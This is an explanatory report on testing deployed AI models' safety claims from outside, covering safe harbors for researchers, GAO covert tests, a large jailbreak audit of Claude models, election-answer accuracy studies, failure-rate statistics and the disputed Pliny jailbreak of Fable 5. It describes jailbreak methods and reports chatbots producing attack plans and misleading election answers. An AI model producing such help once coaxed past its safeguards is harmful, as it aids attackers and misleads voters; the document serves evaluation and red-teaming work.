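The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. On October 28, 2026, it sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.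 An exemption for AI research would give testers some certainty, but given the office's reasoning in 2024, it would remove only a small part of their risk.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Many companies already offer one for conventional security research. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers extend it to tests for any behaviour that their usage policies forbid, including harmful outputs.

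The proposal has two parts because a tester can lose access without going to court. Under the legal part, the developer would promise not to bring DMCA claims, would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and would waive its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith. The developer could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to be in their existing policies.

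Under the technical half, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for how they used their access. The University of Michigan had a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Alternatively, developers could keep making these decisions but offer a transparent appeal with published criteria and reasons.

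In return, testers would accept the usual duties of security research. They would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) later told the Copyright Office that the number of signatories was a sign that legal uncertainty was discouraging research. The letter is good evidence that many people in the field were worried, but it doesn't show how much research they gave up, which is hard to measure because people who never start a project leave little trace. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies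 on people who did choose to do such research. They also think the burden is uneven. Klyman and colleagues write that much of the published work comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess, while less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some also fear hurting their chances of getting a job at those companies.

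Developers have adopted little of the proposal. OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope still somewhat ambiguous. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated their finding that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Many leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for similar protection for social media research, reported that a follow-up paper by 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), still called for safe harbors. Klyman and colleagues say some companies support the idea, but several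 had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

### HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne published a standard text that companies can adopt instead of writing their own. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized research. HackerOne's guidance covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, so it includes the tests that the Justice Department's policy may not cover.

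Under the guidance, if a company and a researcher disagree about whether something was done in good faith, they should look to common practice in security research, and the company should not settle the matter alone. The company also cannot withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement. These terms improve on a policy that leaves everything to the developer's discretion.

HackerOne's older safe harbor, for conventional security research, is on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic among the organisations that "trust HackerOne", which makes Anthropic a customer but not necessarily an adopter. The examples in HackerOne's guidance, including the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors, are also of security safe harbors. Testers can check a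 company's programme page on HackerOne, which shows a badge and the text of each safe harbor the company has adopted. They should also read the programme's scope, because adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't add any systems to it.

The safe harbor covers AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, and the adopter can make promises only on its own behalf. For example, a retailer that adopts it for a shopping assistant built on Claude can promise not to sue someone who jailbreaks the assistant, but it can't waive Anthropic's terms or stop Anthropic from blocking the traffic. If the tester exposes a customer's data, the retailer also can't waive the customer's legal claims. It could only support the tester against them.

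Prosecutors are not bound either, but the company's authorization should still help testers, since the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act both depend on whether access was authorized. Authorization does not help under laws about the content itself.

HackerOne's announcement also includes no promise to keep testers' accounts open. The exemption from the terms may remove the reason for a ban, but an automated system that detects repeated harmful requests might still ban an exempt tester. The new standard therefore resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal much more than the technical half.

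### Whether attackers could claim to be researchers

Developers could object to a safe harbor because attackers would claim to be researchers. If a developer promised not to take action against researchers' accounts, a criminal who had got a model to write malware could say it was a test.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, which others can check afterwards, rather than on who they said they were. Someone who sold the malware or never reported the flaw would have broken the rules and lost the protection. This answer is convincing on lawsuits, because a developer gives up very little by promising not to sue people who follow its rules if it can still sue anyone who turns out to have broken them.

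The case for checking a tester's intent afterwards is less convincing for account suspensions, because an attacker may already have used the output by then. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty in protecting accounts, so they suggest approval in advance or an appeal. An appeal seems easier for a developer to accept, because the developer can suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it when the researcher shows what the test was for. This delays the researcher but gives an attacker no advantage. Fear of impostors is therefore a poor reason to refuse appeals, although handling them would take staff time.

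Safety testing can add some risk, because a careless tester could leak a working jailbreak to people who would never have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues go too far in writing that it brings no additional safety risks on the grounds that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. But the terms of service already deter careful testers far more than they deter criminals, so the developer may learn about a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

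### Testing without a safe harbor

The safest choice is to test claims that can be checked without attacking the model, as ISD did with its questions about the midterms. Many claims about accuracy, false positives and consistency can be checked this way.

A tester who wants to check a model's resistance to misuse can ask the developer for permission. CyberScoop describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, who apply and are vetted, and a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. OpenAI commissions the network's work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues heard of applicants to such programmes who never got an answer, and a tester who gets no reply still has no permission. Permission may come with limits on what the tester can publish. Asking is still worthwhile, preferably in writing and with a description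 of the exact test. HackerOne advises researchers to clarify borderline cases before they begin.

Open-weight models avoid the account problem, which Longpre and colleagues say is one reason so much research used Meta's Llama models. Testers are still subject to the licence and the criminal law. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended users' rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. The larger drawback is that an open model is a different product, so jailbreaking one provides very little evidence about whether Fable 5's classifiers work.

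Testers who go ahead without permission can still behave as if a safe harbor applied, by using their own account, doing no more than they need to prove the point, keeping a record of what they did and why, and reporting promptly. None of this binds the developer, but it would help show good faith later. A university or newspaper with its own lawyers is much better placed to take this risk than a private individual. If the developer closes the account, opening another is unwise, even though the Copyright Office thinks section 1201 allows it. Doing so would probably breach the terms again, and the developer could argue under the CFAA that the ban had withdrawn any authorization.

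There are some claims an outsider should not test at all. For example, someone who suspects that an image generator will produce sexual images of children should report the suspicion and explain the reasons for it, but not try to confirm it.

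## Testing a deployed model from outside

Outsiders who can lawfully test a claim have four main ways to look for failures. They can notice failures in everyday use, pose as ordinary users, send the model a large fixed set of requests, or invite many people to attack it. The best method depends mostly on the claim. A failure found by accident may disprove an absolute claim, but telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 10% takes a systematic audit.

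### Everyday use and open challenges

Everyday use turns up failures that nobody thought to test for, as it did in 2025 when users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4o had started flattering them. Users also work with the real product, with its filters and standing instructions in place. But their reports don't show how often the model fails, because few users post an answer that was fine. A hundred screenshots of bad answers could come from a model that fails one time in ten or one time in a million.

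A screenshot may leave out what caused the answer, such as earlier messages or the user's saved preferences. Someone who notices a failure should first repeat the request in a new conversation, then ask someone else to try it from another account. If the failure recurs, it is worth testing properly. If it doesn't, the report is still a useful lead, but it is weak evidence against any claim except a claim that the model never fails that way.

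Open challenges are searches for the best attack. The four people who beat Anthropic's 2025 challenge showed what a determined person could do, but not how often an ordinary harmful request would get through. Outsiders can rarely hold a challenge against a commercial model, because they would be inviting hundreds of people to break the developer's terms. The developer usually runs the challenge and chooses the target, the rules and the prize, so the result is mostly another claim for outsiders to check.

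### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, covertly tested four AI products in spring 2026. It released the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. GAO has long tested government bodies this way. GAO (2007) told Congress that officials learn of an operation only after it ends, when its investigators brief them on the results and suggest remedies. The people being tested therefore can't prepare. With AI products, secrecy probably matters most for testing how a developer monitors its users, since a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers may treat them differently.

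Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO set up the tests. GAO relied on usage statistics to pick the four most used platforms as of April. After talking with experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each platform one scenario and a letter from A to D, and reported the results by letter.

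GAO got all four platforms to produce information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with techniques it describes as common. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was viable.

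Because all four platforms failed, readers know that Claude produced a plan in one of the scenarios, even though the letters conceal which one. These failures contradict any claim that the safeguards on these products reliably prevented such help that spring. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it could not choose the one each platform was most likely to fail. The results still don't show how the platforms compare, because each faced only one scenario.

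The tests also show only whether a tester who kept trying eventually got a plan, not what share of requests got past the safeguards. That is closer to what a developer should worry about, but it can't contradict a claim such as "blocks 99% of attempts". If we treat the four platforms as independent trials with the same chance of success, that chance would have to be at least about 47% for testers to succeed on all four at least 5% of the time. This figure applies to testers as skilled as GAO's. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and it did not measure how a novice would do.

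GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim about uplift may well be right, but measuring the time saved would require having people plan the same attacks without AI. GAO mentions no such comparison in its summary. The tests are much better evidence that the safeguards failed than of how much the failure would help an attacker.

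Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would continue to improve safety. That reply doesn't dispute the findings or show that the companies have fixed the faults. The products have also changed. GAO almost certainly tested a Claude model older than Fable 5, which came out in June, so a claim about Claude in late 2026 would need a newer test to support it.

### An audit of three Claude models

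Audits with a large, fixed set of requests can measure how often models comply and compare them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and misinformation. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attack prompts, so no human expert had to.

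Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four kinds of attack on the first two models but only two on Fable 5.1, so the comparison of all three models uses only those two. In the adaptive attack, the attacking model revises its approach after seeing the target's response. In the other, it gets one attempt and no feedback. The two attacks together total 15,652 attempts on each model.

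A fast automatic scorer picked out the possible successes. Five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, then examined these, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful. Franco also published what the results would have been under other rules:

| Share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 judges rated the answer harmful | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
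| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the audit's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Model gave any answer at all | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, which supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards improved on those of its earlier models. The improvement was largest in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had concentrated its new classifiers. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8. This low rate helps explain why Fable 5 withstood all 2,000 submissions in Anthropic's private cybersecurity competition but failed hundreds of times in Franco's audit, where most of its failures were on other subjects. It failed 21.7% of the time on misinformation, the highest rate of the three models.

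The audit neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak. The attacking model wrote a new prompt for each request, so each of its many successes is a narrow jailbreak. To test for a universal one, an auditor would have to apply a single successful method, unchanged, to many other requests.

Surprisingly, attacks succeeded about three times as often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, as against Fable 5. Chance can't explain the difference, because with so many attempts the 95% intervals are roughly 2.5% to 3.0% for Fable 5 and 7.8% to 8.6% for Fable 5.1. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, so some of the difference may come from a better attacker rather than a weaker target.

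Franco gives several reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains all of the changes in success rates. One is that the adaptive attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, and a stronger attacker should not make the target look safer. Another, less convincing reason is that a stronger attacker should improve both kinds of attack by about the same amount, but success with a single attempt rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the adaptive attack rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. An attacker that gets no feedback depends entirely on its first prompt, so better prompt writing could help it more.

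Franco concludes that the evidence supports the direction of the change but not its size, and that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question. That seems right. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but it would be a mistake to call it three times less safe. The paper includes no reply from Anthropic, which could have said whether it changed the safeguards between the two versions.

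Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also needs interpretation, because Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the adaptive attempts that did get an answer, the success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. With single attempts, Fable 5 kept a clear lead, at 0.7% against 3.1% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies support a safety claim about the product, but they are hardly evidence of the underlying model's judgement.

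All these rates probably leave out some harmful answers, because the judges saw only the answers that the first scorer had flagged. No person has checked the judges' decisions on a large scale, but Franco read a small random sample of the answers that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth began like refusals, but most of those went on to supply what the attacker wanted, so anyone checking such answers has to read them to the end.

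### Why the product and the developer interface need separate tests

Franco sent the requests through an interface for software developers, as most auditors do, because it lets a program send thousands of them. But a finished product may have instructions, filters and monitoring that the interface lacks. Franco says these would reduce an attacker's success in practice.

The same difference was central to Anthropic's dispute with the nonprofit that tested chatbots before the US midterms. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) explain in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the nonprofit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital, which had analysed 151,872 answers from seven products by late October. The questions were about 63 close races. Dewey Digital took them word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions,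 so they resemble what voters really ask.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Results depended more on the platform than on the question. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic's objection about inactive safeguards has some merit. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration*, users who ask about registration, polling places or election dates on Claude.ai see a banner, which for the midterms directed them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. A program that collects answers through the developer interface gets no banner. In an older statement on elections, Anthropic also listed changes to users' prompts on Claude.ai separately from its auditing of use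 through the developer interface.

However, a banner does not correct a wrong answer, and many users will read the answer and ignore the banner. The nonprofit got comparable results on the website, but how much they show depends on how many questions it asked there. Suppose Claude answered 33 of 100 questions wrong through the developer interface and 25 of 100 wrong on the website. The website's error rate would be 8 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 20 points lower to 5 points higher. A tester would need about 500 questions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points, or somewhat fewer if both sides got the same questions.

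The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test in June seems to support the nonprofit. ISD found that 89% of GPT-5.5's answers to plain English questions were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT has now done much better than Claude in two independent tests, although ISD also marked down answers that were only incomplete. But ISD tested both models through a developer interface, which it acknowledges may lack the election safeguards voters would have had. Its result therefore can't be used to answer Anthropic's objection.

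Meta offered no comparable interface, so ISD's analysts had to test its chatbot by posing as ordinary users. They created new accounts with no link to existing ones and used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in the right state. They typed all 400 questions by hand and reset the chatbot's memory after each one. The chatbot, which runs on Muse Spark, gave accurate and complete answers to 61% of the plain English questions.

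Testing Meta's product by hand was slower than using a program, and ISD could not be sure that the reset had cleared everything. But ISD was testing the product that people use, so Meta could not have objected as Anthropic did. ISD warns that Meta's figures are not directly comparable with the others because the method was different. The best way to compare the companies would have been to test all six products by hand, with fewer questions if necessary.

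Testers who pose as users must match the users a safety claim covers. If a developer promises extra protection for teenagers, an account registered to an adult may never trigger it. The tester needs an account that the product treats as a teenager's, and should record how the account got that status.

Results from the developer interface are useful because many businesses build chatbots on it, and their customers may get the model without any of the safeguards on the developer's website. Testers should therefore report results from the interface and the website separately, and compare each with claims about the service they tested. A failure on the interface doesn't by itself contradict a promise about Claude.ai, and customers of another company's chatbot can take little assurance from a good result on Claude.ai.

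### Choosing the requests

A failure rate applies only to the set of requests tested. ISD picked ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely, so its 29% failure rate for plain English questions is not an estimate for the whole country. ISD also sent each model five leading questions per state, based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models handled these much better, and none agreed with the claims more than 4% of the time. A tester who had asked only the leading questions would have concluded that the chatbots were quite reliable.

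For claims about ordinary use, the best test requests are ones that people really make, such as the autocomplete questions. Misuse is harder to sample because nobody outside the companies knows what mixture of harmful requests a model receives. Franco's 55 subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each, and the overall failure rate depends heavily on this mixture. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation but only about 1% of those involving cybersecurity. Results by category are therefore more useful than the total, especially for checking a claim about one kind of misuse.

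### Five decisions before testing

Testers should use the same version of the model throughout a test. The developer interface often lets them name an exact version. A consumer app usually doesn't, so they should finish quickly and record the date and time of every answer. A product can change during a long test. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that the platforms sharply reduced their citations of social media in October, while the test was still running, so an average over the whole period would describe neither the earlier products nor the later ones. Microsoft also told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure for Copilot may already be out of date. To compare a new model with its predecessor, testers should run both at the same time, with the same requests and, if there is an attacker, the same attacker.

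Testers should then record every setting that could change the answer, including the interface, the type of subscription, any standing instructions, the user's location, whether web search is on, and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. With Fable 5, they should also note whether Opus 4.8 replied instead. The language of the question matters too. ISD found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English but only 55% in Spanish. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

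The third decision is how many times to repeat each request, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing an error that appears 30% of the time. Asking five times, each in a new conversation, reduces that chance to about 17%. ISD ran each prompt once and describes its results as a snapshot. That was reasonable for a survey of many questions, but it means small differences between models may be due to chance.

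When testers try each request more than once, they need to say what their percentages count. Franco's 8.19% for Fable 5.1 is the share of attempts that succeeded, with two attacks tried on each request. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must be between 8.8%, the rate for the adaptive attack alone, and 16.4%, which would mean the two attacks never succeeded on the same request. The share of attempts is the right figure for a claim about how often attacks succeed, but the share of requests is better for a claim about what a persistent attacker can get.

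Testers should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. All of Franco's requests were harmful, so the audit can't show whether Fable 5 often gave no answer because it was cautious about harm or would also have given no answer to many harmless requests. Harmless requests also reveal technical faults, which can look like refusals. One of Franco's attacks on Fable 5 stopped halfway because of a bug in the software that sent the requests.

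Finally, testers should write down what counts as a failure before they see any answers. ISD did this well, compiling full answers to all its plain questions from official sources before it scored the models. Testers can score severity later, but the line between success and failure should not move. In the nonprofit's October sample, the error rate was 13.9% if any wrong or outdated fact counted, but 5.9% if only answers that could mislead a voter did. Without a rule set in advance, someone who wanted to criticize or defend the chatbots could pick whichever rate suited them.

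Franco changed the rule during the study. An earlier version used three judges, but one of them approved at least 99% of answers, so in effect a single judge's vote decided the result. Five judges are clearly better. Publishing the results for every possible threshold removes most of the suspicion a late change would otherwise cause, and it lets readers see which conclusions depend on the rule. Fable 5 did best at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough and better when three or more were needed.

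### What 14 failures in 100 requests would show

Suppose that a tester sends 100 different requests to a chatbot and 14 of the answers fail under the rule. The best estimate of the failure rate is 14%, but another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different number. A 95% interval puts a lower as well as an upper bound on the true rate. A good formula for it, which statisticians call the Wilson interval, is

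(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate (0.14), *n* is the number of requests (100) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is roughly 8.5% to 22%. If the developer had claimed a failure rate of 5% on such requests, this would be good evidence against the claim. It would not contradict a claim of 10%, even though 14 is more than 10.

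More requests make the interval narrower, but slowly. With 140 failures in 1,000 requests, it would be about 12% to 16%, which is roughly a third as wide for ten times as many requests. Comparing two models takes even more data. If the older version of the chatbot had failed on 8 of 100 requests, the new one's observed failure rate would be 6 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 9 points either way, so the tester could not yet tell whether the new version was worse.

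The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If the tester had reached 100 requests by asking 20 questions five times each, they would not be, because a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers give only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 6% to 30%, which only just excludes the claimed 5%. For estimating an overall rate, asking more questions is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones. Repeats are most useful for finding out whether a particular failure is reliable enough to report.

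## Judging whether an output contradicts the claim

A tester who has got an alarming answer out of a model still has to show that it contradicts something the developer said. There are five things to check, in this order:

1. Did the named model produce the output?
2. Can other people repeat it?
3. Is the content correct and usable?
4. Does it give uplift?
5. Did the developer claim to prevent it?

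The first two checks usually take little effort, while the third and fourth may need a specialist. If another model produced the output, it is not evidence about the named model, and the tester can usually stop there. A tester who finds no uplift should go on to the last check, because a harmless output can still show that a claim was false.

### Where the output came from and whether it recurs

A screenshot is weak evidence of which model wrote something. Anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking one, and even an unedited screenshot may leave out the model's name. A recording of the whole session is harder to fake. A link to the conversation on the developer's own site is better still, because the developer hosts the text. Answers from a developer interface normally come with the model's name and an identifier for the request. If a tester shares the identifier, the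 developer can look up the request in its logs, which would expose a forgery.

Honest testers can also attribute an output to the wrong model. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and innocent requests can trigger this. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) describes a case in which its author was using Fable 5 to find research on jailbreaks when a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 took over. The author saw the switch, but a program that saves only the text of each answer could easily miss it, and other products may switch models without telling anyone. The risk is higher when several AI agents work together, because one agent may run on a different model and its text can end up in the final answer. Asking the model for its name isn't a reliable check, since models often get it wrong.

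If a user chooses Fable 5 but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, writes the answer, that answer isn't evidence about Fable 5's own behaviour. A seriously dangerous answer would still count against a claim about the product, because the user received it after choosing Fable 5.

Anyone who repeats the request to see whether a failure recurs should report the number of tries as well as the successes. If a second person tries 20 times without success, the method could still work on up to about 14% of tries (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The second person should try on the same day if possible, because developers have strong reason to change their safeguards quickly once a jailbreak is public. Failing to reproduce the result a week later doesn't show that the first report was false, since the safeguards may have changed by then.

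### Whether the content is correct and what it adds

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a wrong answer, and an invented procedure can look as convincing as a real one. Testers can check code by running it on an isolated machine against software they own. Nobody should check instructions for a weapon by following them, so a specialist has to read them. The specialist should write a few specific yes-or-no questions before seeing the answer, because otherwise polished prose can sway their judgement.

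Automatic scoring is faster but can miss errors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a bug bounty for generative AI, describes a test on a biological weapons topic. The scorer looks for expected elements and numerical values, and 0DIN accepts answers that score at least 70%. A text could contain all the expected elements and still be useless in practice. The grader in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge used an answer from an unprotected model as its standard, so it could have missed an error that both this model and the tested model made.

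An output is also less usable the more work the user has to do to find the correct parts. Suppose a jailbroken model lists ten flaws in a program and only one is real. An expert who needs an hour to check each flaw will spend ten hours on the list, and a novice may not be able to tell which one is real. Anthropic treats this as a reason to rate a jailbreak as less severe, because the attacker has to supply the expert judgement that the output was supposed to replace.

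Judging uplift requires comparing the model's output with what the user could have got without it. For a software flaw, the tester can run ordinary scanners and put the same question to other widely available models. Anthropic did this with the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June. Resilient Cyber reports that several less capable models, even Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the results.

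When a model gives written instructions, testers often just search the web for the same facts. That can understate uplift, because searching is much easier for someone who has already read the answer. Facts that are each public may also be hard to combine, as with the attack plans in the GAO's tests.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains more useful questions than whether something is online, including which bottleneck the model removes, how it changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, and what human work and physical constraints remain. A perfect recipe gives little uplift to someone who can't get the ingredients, but a trained person may need only one missing detail. The best evidence would come from a trial in which people attempted a harmless stand-in for the task with and without the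 model, but few outsiders can afford one.

### What the developer claimed to prevent

For the last check, the tester compares the output with the exact wording the claim had on the day of the test. Keeping a dated copy of that wording protects against testers trying to disprove a stronger claim than the developer made, and against developers narrowing a claim after someone has disproved it.

The tester also needs to know whether a safeguard failed. An answer may have got through because the classifier correctly labelled it harmless. As a control, the tester can first make the same request without a jailbreak. If the product blocks the plain request but answers the jailbroken one in detail, the jailbreak has defeated a working safeguard. If the product answers both, the jailbreak may have made no difference, although the answer to the plain request could itself contradict a claim.

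### Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a person known for jailbreaking AI models under the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said a method involving several AI agents had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model.

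Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the classifiers, which run separately. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

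Outsiders could not complete the first check, confirming where the outputs came from, because they had only screenshots and Anthropic had the logs. Anthropic's statement is plausible, because a setup with several agents can easily mix text from different models. Opus 4.8 may also have written some of the answers after a classifier blocked the request, in which case those screenshots would be evidence that the classifiers worked. But Anthropic's reply implies that Fable 5 wrote some of the outputs.

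Outsiders also had little evidence for the second check. SecurityWeek mentions no independent replication, and VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed.

The nearest thing to an independent test came in July, when the nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. This supports Anthropic's general view of its safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about June because Anthropic had made its cybersecurity classifier stricter by the time it brought Fable 5 back.

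A model that withstands one test may still be breakable. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Outsiders had a better chance of checking correctness and uplift, at least where the screenshots were legible. A specialist could say whether the text was correct, and anyone could look for the same information in public sources. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's review of recent use, which depends on how well its monitoring detects successful jailbreaks.

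The last check favours Anthropic. It had said that its classifiers guarded against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so an answer about psychological manipulation would be evidence about the model's trained refusals, not those classifiers. Its statement that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak described tests that were already over, so Pliny's post could not make it false. A genuine universal jailbreak so soon after launch would have contradicted Anthropic's forecast that the cybersecurity classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack, but the screenshots did not prove that there was one.

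The supposed system prompt doesn't support Pliny's case either. VPN Central notes that Anthropic had not confirmed it as genuine or complete. In July, Anthropic wrote that it publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them.

Pliny probably did get past some of Fable 5's trained refusals, but there is no good public evidence that they got past the classifiers. Anthropic was right to separate the two in its reply, but it defined a jailbreak too narrowly. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. A few weeks later, it defined jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and listed safety training as one of those safeguards. By that definition, Pliny's method was a jailbreak, though perhaps a trivial one.

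More evidence could have settled most of the dispute without anyone publishing harmful text. Pliny could have shown that the product blocked the plain requests and given the full records to a neutral expert. Anthropic could then have told the expert which model answered each request and whether a classifier had checked it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cyberdefence programme. Anthropic based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for discussing the risk from a jailbreak, which they had lacked in June.

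Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. The ends of each axis, as Anthropic and Resilient Cyber describe them, are:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
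| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about how much the output helps someone who knows cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization is about how much skill with language models the attacker needs. For discoverability, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step as a technique that testers could find with standard red-teaming effort.

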